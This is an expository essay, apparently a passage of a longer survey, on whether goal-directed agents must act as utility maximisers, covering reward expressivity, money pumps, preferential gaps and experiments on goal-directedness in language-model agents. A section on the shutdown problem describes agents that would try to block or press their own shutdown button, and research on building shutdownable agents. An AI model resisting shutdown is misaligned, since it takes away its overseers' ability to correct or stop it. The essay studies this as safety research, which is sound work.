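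One could instead change the goal to "be 95 per cent sure of having 100 parts". *A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers this and doubts that it works, because the machine could never be certain that it was 95 per cent sure, and would start checking that. The doubt is fair if the machine maximises its chance of meeting the new goal. It does not apply to a program that simply halts when a number in its memory passes 0.95, any more than a thermostat needs to be certain of the temperature before it switches off. The threshold works as a rule for dropping the goal, and stops working when it becomes one more thing to maximise. (It is no guarantee of modest behaviour either. An agent could reach 95 per cent by starting up a factory that nobody can turn off.)

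### A utility function for any behaviour

We can still describe the agent with the threshold as maximising utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it stops at 95 per cent and 0 to every other history. Since the agent stops at 95 per cent, it maximises this function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the trick works for any agent. Take whatever policy the agent follows, and define:

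U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can score more. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function, as does an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a randomly generated list of actions. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains much the same construction, with a reward of +1 for each action that matches the desired policy and −1 for each that does not.

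This need not conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires preferences to meet four conditions, because most of those conditions concern lotteries. If an observer knows exactly what each action leads to and counts whole histories as outcomes, the agent never chooses between lotteries, and the only remaining condition is that its preferences are not circular. The observer can always meet that condition by ranking the history the agent chose above all the others.

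Every agent therefore maximises some utility function, so knowing that an agent does this doesn't help predict its behaviour. It doesn't imply, for example, that the agent will seek resources or resist being switched off, because the twitching robot has no use for resources. Shah agrees that nobody would build a highly intelligent machine that only twitched, but he argues that this is a fact about the people who build machines and can't be derived from the mathematics of utility.

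### Which restrictions give the claim content

The claim rules out some behaviour only once its defender limits which utility functions are allowed. He could allow only functions of the final outcome, such as how many parts exist or where the parcels are. This excludes the agent that turns down a free recount. It also excludes many things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise along the way. Shah points out that snapshots of the world cannot capture everything of interest, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system's utility function would be about snapshots.

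A second option is to require the function to be simple. Shah expects an agent that stores an explicit utility function to behave as if it had goals most of the time, because a function that fits in the agent's memory has to be fairly simple. A function that rewards parcels on the right desks is short, and we can use it to predict roughly what the robot will do in a building it has never entered. The function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does is as long as a complete list of the robot's actions, and nobody can write it for the new building without already knowing what the robot will do there.

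A utility function is not always the simpler description, though. "Never lie" is a short rule about actions, but it is awkward to express as a utility function over outcomes, because the function has to give a low score to histories in which one lie prevents ten others. The rule would be better for predicting how a person who never lies will behave.

The defender could also commit to using one utility function in many situations. He might work out a function from watching the robot fetch keys, then use it to predict what the robot will do when the lift breaks or a corridor floods. He has learned something about the robot if the prediction succeeds, but if he needs a new function for each emergency, he is only recording what the robot did.

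### What a reward function can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually give an agent a "Markov" reward, which depends only on its present state and action and not on how it got there, a restriction they have studied very precisely. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such a reward. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), the field uses "goal" both for maximising that sum and for particular accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon. The hypothesis connects the two uses, so it is a version of the claim that goals reduce to utilities.

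In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test this by imagining that Alice must find a reward that makes a learning agent, Bob, do a task she has in mind. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob might take. They prove that for each kind there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Alice doesn't mind which direction Bob picks, but a reward that depends only on his current square and action can't reflect whether he has just changed direction.

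A version with the delivery robot shows why. On each shift the robot passes two charging points, and it should use exactly one of them. Let the rewards be a for using the first point, b for passing it, c for using the second and d for passing it. The four policies score:

- First point only: a + d
- Second point only: b + c
- Both points: a + c
- Neither point: b + d

The rewards of the two good policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two bad ones. So no choice of rewards can make both good policies score higher than both bad ones. Discounting later rewards changes c and d, but the two totals remain equal.

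Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. However, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working. This result also applies to the defender who promised to use one function everywhere.

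The charging problem disappears if the robot's state records whether it has already charged on this shift, because the reward for using the second point can then depend on that record. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show how widely this remedy applies. They treat goals as preferences between histories of what the agent observes and does. If those preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, there is a utility function over histories, and the reward for each new step can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. This works whenever the conditions hold, but calculating the reward requires a complete record of the past.

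For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It amounts to requiring that utility have this form:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. A step can add its own reward and make everything after it matter less, but it cannot reverse which of two later histories is preferred. The charging task breaks this condition because the robot should skip the second point if it used the first, and use the second if it did not. Under their interpretation of the hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues prove that goals reduce to a Markov reward if and only if the goals meet all five conditions. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* similarly finds that a plain sum of rewards, without the multiplier γ, is enough only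 under a still stricter condition.

Some ordinary goals break the older conditions instead. Suppose the robot should deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that its plans do not drain the battery on average. It has three plans:

| Plan | Parcels | Change in battery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 6 | −10 |
| C | 0 | +10 |

The robot prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin, following C on tails and either A or B on heads. The toss between A and C gives an average of 1 parcel and a gain of 5 in charge, while the toss between B and C gives an average of 3 parcels and no change in charge. Both are within the limit, so the robot now prefers the toss with B, which delivers more parcels. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with a limit on an average do not always fit the hypothesis.

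Attitudes to risk can also prevent a goal from being expressed as a Markov reward. In another of their cases, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It has to remember the first result to do this, so adding that result to the state solves the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when goals with several objectives or sensitivity to risk can be expressed as a Markov reward.

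If an agent has no view about how two options compare, its goals can't be rewritten as maximising utility, however much memory it has. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes such agents from the start, and recommends staying open to other ways of expressing goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

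### Encoding an agent that changes its goals

In all these results, the agent has its preferences before it does anything. The obvious way to include an agent that adopts and drops goals is to add a list of its current goals to its state and reward it for achieving whatever is on the list, but this fails if the agent also controls the list. A reward-maximising robot in a corridor would drop "deliver the parcel to the third floor" and adopt "be in this corridor", which it has already achieved. To prevent that, the designer would have to make the reward depend on whether the robot was right to adopt each goal, and would need a standard for judging that.

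Someone who wants to rewrite goal pursuit as maximising utility could put dates in the utility function, but the dated function can predict the wrong behaviour. Suppose that a robot delivers parcels on Monday and, on Tuesday, generates a new goal of cleaning windows. The dated function gives 1 for each parcel delivered on Monday and 1 for each window cleaned on Tuesday. Suppose also that on Monday the robot could give up one delivery to collect some cloths, which would let it clean five more windows the next day. A maximiser of the dated function would collect the cloths, but the robot delivers the parcel because it does not yet have the goal of cleaning windows.

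The defender can repair the function by deducting points for collecting cloths on Monday, but he will then need further repairs for ladders and for charging the battery overnight. Once he has made them all, the function rewards the robot for doing whatever its rules for adopting and dropping goals would have it do. This is Shah's construction again, and writing it down requires knowing those rules first.

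A better encoding uses a sum like the one in Haddawy and Hanks's model, but lets its terms change:

Uₜ(c) = Σ_{i in Gₜ} kᵢ · Uᵢ(c)

Gₜ is the set of goals the robot has at time t, and a separate rule determines the next set from the current one and what the robot has learned. The goal refinements of Cardona-Rivera and colleagues are one way to write such a rule. On Monday the sum contains parcels and the battery, and it predicts which the robot will sacrifice for the other. The rule predicts that windows will enter the sum on Tuesday. The sum and the rule can each be wrong independently, which makes the model easy to test. The model uses utilities throughout, but it does not describe the robot as maximising one fixed utility function.

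A single fixed utility function can still be the better model when the new goals are only means to an old one. If the robot wants keys only to make deliveries, "deliver parcels" is enough to predict when it will fetch them, whereas a rule for adopting and dropping goals would have to include keys, lift passes and everything else the robot might need.

The robot that keeps collecting keys when it has nothing to deliver is harder to describe as maximising utility. A utility function over its whole history can fit this behaviour afterwards, but nobody would have had a reason to write that function beforehand. An engineer who knew that the robot's learning rule attached value to whatever had often preceded a delivery could have predicted the collecting before it began.

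## Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to maximise utility

Shah's construction fits a utility function to anything an agent does, so it cannot show that capable agents will behave in one way rather than another. Omohundro and Yudkowsky offered an argument that would show this. They claimed that an agent has to act as if it maximises expected utility, or else others can take things from it for nothing. In outline:

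1. If an agent does not act as if it maximises expected utility, somebody can offer it a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Highly capable agents will not fall for such trades.
3. So highly capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales explains why people expect capable agents to avoid these losses. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and a competent system doesn't give things away for nothing. Levine adds that competition may weed out exploitable agents even if nobody designs them to maximise anything.

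### Pumping money out of circular preferences

The standard example of such a series of trades is a "money pump". In Bales's version, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, but three pence poorer. It makes each trade because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. If it starts with £10 and its preferences stay the same, it can go round 333 times before it runs out of money.

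A circle of trades is a loss only if the agent gained nothing along the way. One could say that the agent wanted a banana at one moment and a carrot at the next, in which case it got what it paid for. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an example where this description fits. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been exploited, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

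The money pump argument is a good reason to expect capable agents not to have circular preferences. But an agent without circular preferences can still fail to maximise utility, most importantly by having no view about how some of its options compare.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the doubt with a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She doesn't prefer either one, but she isn't indifferent between them, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it doesn't.

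Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. Suppose she has A+ and someone offers her the album for it. She accepts, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. The same person then offers her the egg alone for the album. She accepts again and has now lost a dollar.

No single utility function fits her preferences. It would have to give the album the same utility as the egg and the same utility as the egg with a dollar, because she has no preference between the album and either one. But she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg, so their utilities must differ. Decision theorists can represent her with several utility functions, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) does in a more general setting. One function might give the album 10, the egg with a dollar 6 and the egg 5, and another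 might give the album 3 and leave the other two unchanged. She prefers one thing to another only when all the functions give it a higher utility.

Her loss differs from the fruit trader's, because she did not prefer what she got in either swap and could have declined both. Thornley therefore suggests that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, she can still swap the egg and dollar for the album. When she is then offered the egg alone, she refuses, because she has already given up the egg with a dollar. She keeps the album, which she doesn't rank below anything she has had.

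Following the rule never makes her act against her preferences. Suppose she can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If Y and Z were both worse than X, she would foresee this and take X. So if she goes on, at least one of them, say Z, is not worse than X. The rule may then exclude Y for being worse than X, which leaves her with Z. But she can't prefer Y to Z in this case, because Z would then be worse than Y, and therefore worse than X, which we assumed it is not.

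The proof assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict her own later choices. Without that foresight she might still lose a dollar, but one could blame her ignorance rather than her preferences.

The rule also requires her to remember what she has given up. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a money pump to defend completeness, and he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. On this assumption, taking the bare egg cannot be irrational, since she doesn't rank it below the album and can no longer get the dollar. Thornley replies that people who want to predict what machines will do must instead assume that capable machines will ignore what they have turned down. He sees little reason to believe this, because a machine that remembers can protect itself without acting against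 its preferences.

Edward McClennen had already defended choices of this kind. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes his proposal as a cooperative arrangement between an agent's present and future selves, and notes a doubt about whether people can psychologically stick to it. It may be easier for a machine, since its designer can write the rule into its program. The machine's earlier choices would then limit its later ones, much as intentions do in Bratman's account.

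### Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems

In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem proves the link between avoiding losses and maximising utility, although writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to trades or losses. Neither does Savage's theorem, a similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

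Some results do concern losses, but they do not show that an agent's preferences should be complete. "Dutch book" arguments are about degrees of belief. Someone who thinks that rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and that no rain is also 60 per cent likely will pay 60p for a £1 bet on each. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends £1.20 to win £1. This shows that her probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. The complete class theorem is more relevant, because it connects avoiding inferior strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does.

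Shah disagreed with part of this. He said that all theorems have conditions, and that people leave some of them out when they describe a theorem in ordinary English. He also offered a small theorem about an agent that will name a price for switching from any possible world to any other. If nobody can lead the agent round a series of switches at a net cost to itself, its preferences are not circular. He acknowledged that this assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. He and Thornley eventually agreed that an agent with complete preferences that avoids sure losses must be representable as an expected utility maximiser. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left a condition unstated.

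Even if it was only an omission, it was an important one, because an agent with preferential gaps lacks completeness. Shah himself had argued earlier that these theorems do not require an agent to have preferences, and he agreed that they cannot show that AI is dangerous without a separate reason to think that AI systems will be goal-directed.

Another reader found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Others answered that working out a preference takes effort, so a system might sensibly leave some comparisons unmade. Filling the gaps carelessly can also make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose the owner of the egg tosses a coin to settle each of her two missing comparisons. One time in four, she will end up preferring the album to the egg with a dollar, and the egg alone to the album. Since she already prefers the egg with a dollar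 to the egg alone, her preferences now run in a circle, and anyone can take money from her through repeated trades. She could have managed the original gaps with a rule.

### What survives of the argument

Bales thinks the argument fails, whether or not it is informative. Showing that every agent that isn't a maximiser faces a sure loss requires a money pump for each axiom, and nobody has one for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it will always pay a penny to remove any risk of some disaster, even a risk of one in a billion. This may be strange, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss. Bales adds that an AI system designed to promote wellbeing might reason this way if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

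Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump argument for it succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how machines behave, though he does not argue the point in detail. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, but an observer could still use the dollar test to look for gaps in them, because it is a test of choices. The observer could offer the egg and the album many times, with and without small additions, and see whether the additions ever make the choice predictable.

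Bales mainly doubts whether capable agents will avoid exploitable preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce such preferences. If Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards face fierce competition and still vote this way, so either the exploitation seldom happens or voting has benefits that outweigh it. Bales calls the comparison only suggestive. It is weaker evidence about machines because a board's members have separate interests and may want a vote for reasons of their own, whereas a developer can redesign a machine without needing agreement among its parts.

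He is more persuasive when he argues that consistency may not be worth the effort. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody exploits it, which requires knowing about it and having the right things to offer. A person who wanted to cheat a machine could also just lie to it, and satisfying the axioms would not protect it. Making preferences consistent over every possible situation also takes a huge amount of computation. Developers of a trading system might do better to spend the same effort teaching it about the stock market. More intelligence may even make consistency harder, since an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

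Bales therefore predicts only that pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced AI systems to behave more like expected utility maximisers than they otherwise would, especially in situations they meet often, and most of all where somebody is likely to exploit them. How close they will get is an open question. Predicting what such a system will do also requires evidence about which utility function it approximates. Bales's prediction implies that the delivery robot will choose consistently about doors, lifts and batteries, which it deals with all day, but not that it will do so about whether a cathedral should have taller windows.

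### Pressure towards coherence

Grace defended a similar conclusion two years earlier, in reply to Shah. She accepts his point that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but argues that a coherence argument can still show that some behaviours are more likely than others. If incoherent agents tend to change in a particular direction, we should expect to see more agents of some kinds than of others.

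Her reply depends on distinguishing an agent that looks coherent from one that is. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are happy to sit there. The second couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement and will probably drive off. Similarly, a utility function that an observer invents for Shah's twitching robot does not resolve any conflict among the robot's actual preferences.

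Grace's example of a conflict inside a machine is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and cannot go to the classes, which wastes $52 a year. If the assistant cares about the user's money, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices. Grace adds that the pressure could also come from the people who build the assistant, who may correct it, or from more coherent rivals, which may replace it.

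She also argues that reform usually leaves an agent wanting much the same things, but more consistently. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting something unrelated, such as riding dolphins or making an exact sequence of twitches. It should also get more done because it no longer works against itself, so Grace expects coherent agents to be more goal-directed on average.

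An agent willing to trade a red ball for any number of blue ones from ten to fifteen has a preferential gap, because a small change in the price doesn't settle its choice. It might buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sell it for ten, losing five. But it could prevent this by following Thornley's rule and refusing to sell for fewer than it paid, without settling on a single price such as twelve. Pressure to avoid losses may therefore lead an agent to keep track of its past trades without completing its preferences.

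One highly capable agent that permanently failed to maximise utility would refute Omohundro's claim that all such agents must do so. Grace claims only a tendency, so testing her claim requires evidence about how often and how quickly agents reform. She admits that she does not know how strong the pressure to reform is. Humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, although software may be much easier to change.

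### Committees that trade by unanimous consent

Incomplete preferences can also come from a group. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that an agent with such preferences can be viewed as a committee whose members each maximise their own utility. The committee accepts a trade only if every member gains from it, so no series of trades can return it to where it began with less money. It therefore can't be money-pumped, but it has no single utility function. Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets, which seem hard to exploit even though they don't seem to maximise anything in particular.

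Soares later persuaded him that this was only half the story. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such committees gain by completing their preferences. Their example is a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
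| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that over 40 evenings they start with a mushroom pizza 10 times and are always offered anchovy, and start with an anchovy pizza 30 times and are always offered pepperoni. Because of the vetoes, they keep the pizza they have every time, which gives David a total of 10 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 100 and John 10 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 50.

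If both gave up their vetoes, John would get 100 but David only 90, so David would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell instead propose a contract in which John gives up his veto for certain and a lottery gives David a one-in-three chance of giving up his. On average they would still eat anchovy on 30 evenings, but on the other 10 they would eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. David can expect 110 and John 60, so both should sign. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones, until it becomes a utility maximiser.

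The gain is only an average. If David wins the lottery and keeps his veto, he gets 120 and John gets 40, which is less than John had without a contract. David and John also need to agree on how often each offer will come, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that people with different beliefs may find no lottery that suits them both. They list other difficulties, such as members whose valuations change as they learn more. Readers of the post pointed out that contracts can be expensive to make, and that people with private information often fail to reach bargains that would benefit everyone.

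Thornley objected in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls a "myopic veto rule". This seems right for a single agent. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom and does not rank anchovy against either, so it can plan and make both swaps without going against any preference. John and David cannot do this without a contract, because John knows that David would rather stop at anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore stronger for groups, whose members may not follow through on a shared plan, than for a single agent that can carry out its own.

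*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reply from August 2023, presents theorems to show that agents with preferential gaps need not follow strategies that are worse by their own preferences. A commenter on the paper answered that safety depends on what the agent ends up doing, not on which plans it was free to choose beforehand. This is a fair point, because once the egg's owner has swapped the egg and dollar for the album and refused the egg alone, she has behaved exactly like someone who preferred the album all along.

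### Building in the gaps

The dispute matters to engineers because some want to use preferential gaps to keep AI systems under control. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem by Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. An agent with complete preferences can avoid both behaviours only by being exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and the slightest improvement to either one would end that indifference.

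A preferential gap is more robust. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such a delivery robot would rather deliver ten parcels than eight in a one-hour shift, and thirty rather than twenty in a three-hour shift. But it would have no preference between ten parcels in one hour and thirty in three, and a thirty-first parcel would not change this, so it would have no reason to spend any of its battery guarding the shutdown button. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) develops a reward for training agents to behave this way.

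If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would have an incentive to fill the gaps its designers had built in. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in reduced performance, and that the arguments for needing them rest on assumptions nobody has yet adequately defended.

Other researchers want to keep the gaps in preferences because people have them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises how developers collect human judgements to train AI systems. They typically make a person choose between two answers without letting her say that the two are not comparable. Her choices then look like those of someone who has complete preferences or makes mistakes, when she may have had no preference to report.

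### When the goal changes midway

All these arguments are based on the assumption that the agent's preferences stay the same while it trades. Suppose the delivery robot has some window cloths, and on Monday it uses 1 unit of charge to swap them for a trolley that helps it carry parcels. On Tuesday it adopts the goal of cleaning windows, and uses another unit to swap the trolley for the cloths. It now has the cloths again but 2 units less charge, just as the fruit trader had an apple and three pence less.

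Getting the trolley was right by the robot's Monday goal and wrong by its Tuesday goal, and the reverse is true of trading it back for the cloths. Each swap was therefore a mistake by only one of the goals. But suppose the robot could have borrowed a trolley on Monday for half a unit of charge and kept its cloths. It would have delivered the same number of parcels and started cleaning windows with 1.5 more units of charge. In that case, the robot has lost something whichever goal we judge by. A change of goal clearly causes a loss when another available plan would have served one of the goals better and the other no worse.

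Thornley's rule does not solve this problem. If the robot swapped back on Tuesday, it would have the cloths but 2 units less charge than when it gave them up, which is worse by any standard than the option it turned down. The rule therefore forbids the swap and leaves the robot with a trolley it no longer wants. The proof that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences relies on those preferences not being circular, and the robot's are circular when Monday's and Tuesday's are combined.

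The robot could avoid the loss by foreseeing the change and planning for it, as Alice and her werewolf self might. If it could not have foreseen the new goal, ignorance caused the waste, and keeping its old goal for ever would give up too much to save 1.5 units of charge. Grace's example of a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities shows that the waste can be much greater when goals keep changing back and forth. Bales makes the same observation about democracies, whose preferences change with the party in power, and many countries accept the waste for the sake of elections.

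Making an agent coherent can itself count as a loss. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that builds a successor without the cycle. The successor can't be money-pumped, but it prefers A to C, so it will pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying for a worse outcome.

Even when an agent's preferences are consistent, its owner may have reason to change them. Grace describes an AI system that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Its preferences are consistent, because a ball on Tuesday is a different thing from a ball on Wednesday, and it has no reason of its own to change them. But if its owner has just refused to give thirteen blue balls for a red one, and the system then gives fifteen, the two of them together have done worse than they could have, even though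 the system has lost nothing by its own measure.

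## Whether language-model agents behave like goal-pursuers or utility maximisers

The threat of exploitation may push capable systems towards maximising utility, but it does not guarantee that they will, so only experiments can show whether any existing system does. Language-model agents are the obvious systems to test. In these agents, a language model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Some researchers give such an agent a goal and measure how hard it pursues that goal. Others have language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then check whether a single utility function fits the choices.

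### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They imagine an agent that pursues a candidate utility function U more or less reliably, and ask how much better this imagined agent predicts the real one's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision, the measure is:

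G(U) = max_β E[ log P_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here d is the action that the real agent takes in situation s, n is the number of possible actions, and P_β(d | s) is the probability that the imagined agent would take the same action. The number β sets how reliably the imagined agent follows U. When β is 0, the imagined agent acts at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. The formula uses whichever β best predicts the real agent's actions, so an agent that sometimes makes mistakes can still count as fairly goal-directed.

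Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The imagined agent that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its predictions score 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.

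Shah's construction is a problem for any measure of this kind, because every agent perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards whatever that agent does. MacDermott and colleagues address this by letting the observer choose what the utility function may depend on. For example, it could depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese but not on how the mouse moves. They note that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

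The measure also cannot distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate condition, the agent scores at least as high for that condition as for the target. For example, if the delivery robot can affect the delivery only through whether it has the key, it will score at least as high for having the key as for the delivery, even if it pursues the key only as a means of making the delivery.

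They tried the measure only on simple programs that cross a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for anything much larger. When they enlarged the goal region, the score for reaching it fell, because it is easy to end up in a large region by accident. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's path. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares predicted its path better than a goal of reaching any square in the region.

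### How hard a model tries

An agent that performs badly may not be trying, or it may not be able to do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses on the goal it has been given:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_capable is the result the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A weak model can therefore score 1 by using all of the abilities it has.

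Their tasks use a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It may measure any block as often as it likes, but a typical reading is wrong by several per cent. To find out what the model can do, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of one block, then simulate the towers it would build if it measured every block that carefully. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model could average 17 cm, and that it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

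Another task is to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In a harder version, the model also has to build the towers while random errors disrupt its actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia distract it. In the hardest version, it must also measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on tasks that involved measuring they were so near the maximum that the researchers could not be sure they fell short. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should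 probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and not just about one task.

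This behaviour resembles that of the agent that stops counting parts when it is 95 per cent sure it has a hundred. There was no penalty for measuring and no limit on it, so an agent that cared only about the height of its tower would have kept measuring. A utility description can still fit the behaviour if it includes a small penalty for each step, and Everitt and colleagues accept that training may have taught models to be brief and finish promptly. But a description with this penalty would also have to predict something new, such as how often the model measures when there are ten blocks.

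The scores may not hold for current agents, because Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length before acting. These models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

### Reading an agent's map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model that reasons before acting, which OpenAI released in 2025. It is small, and the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. The agent received a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to mazes.

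The agent took more wrong steps in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as drifting to the right. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

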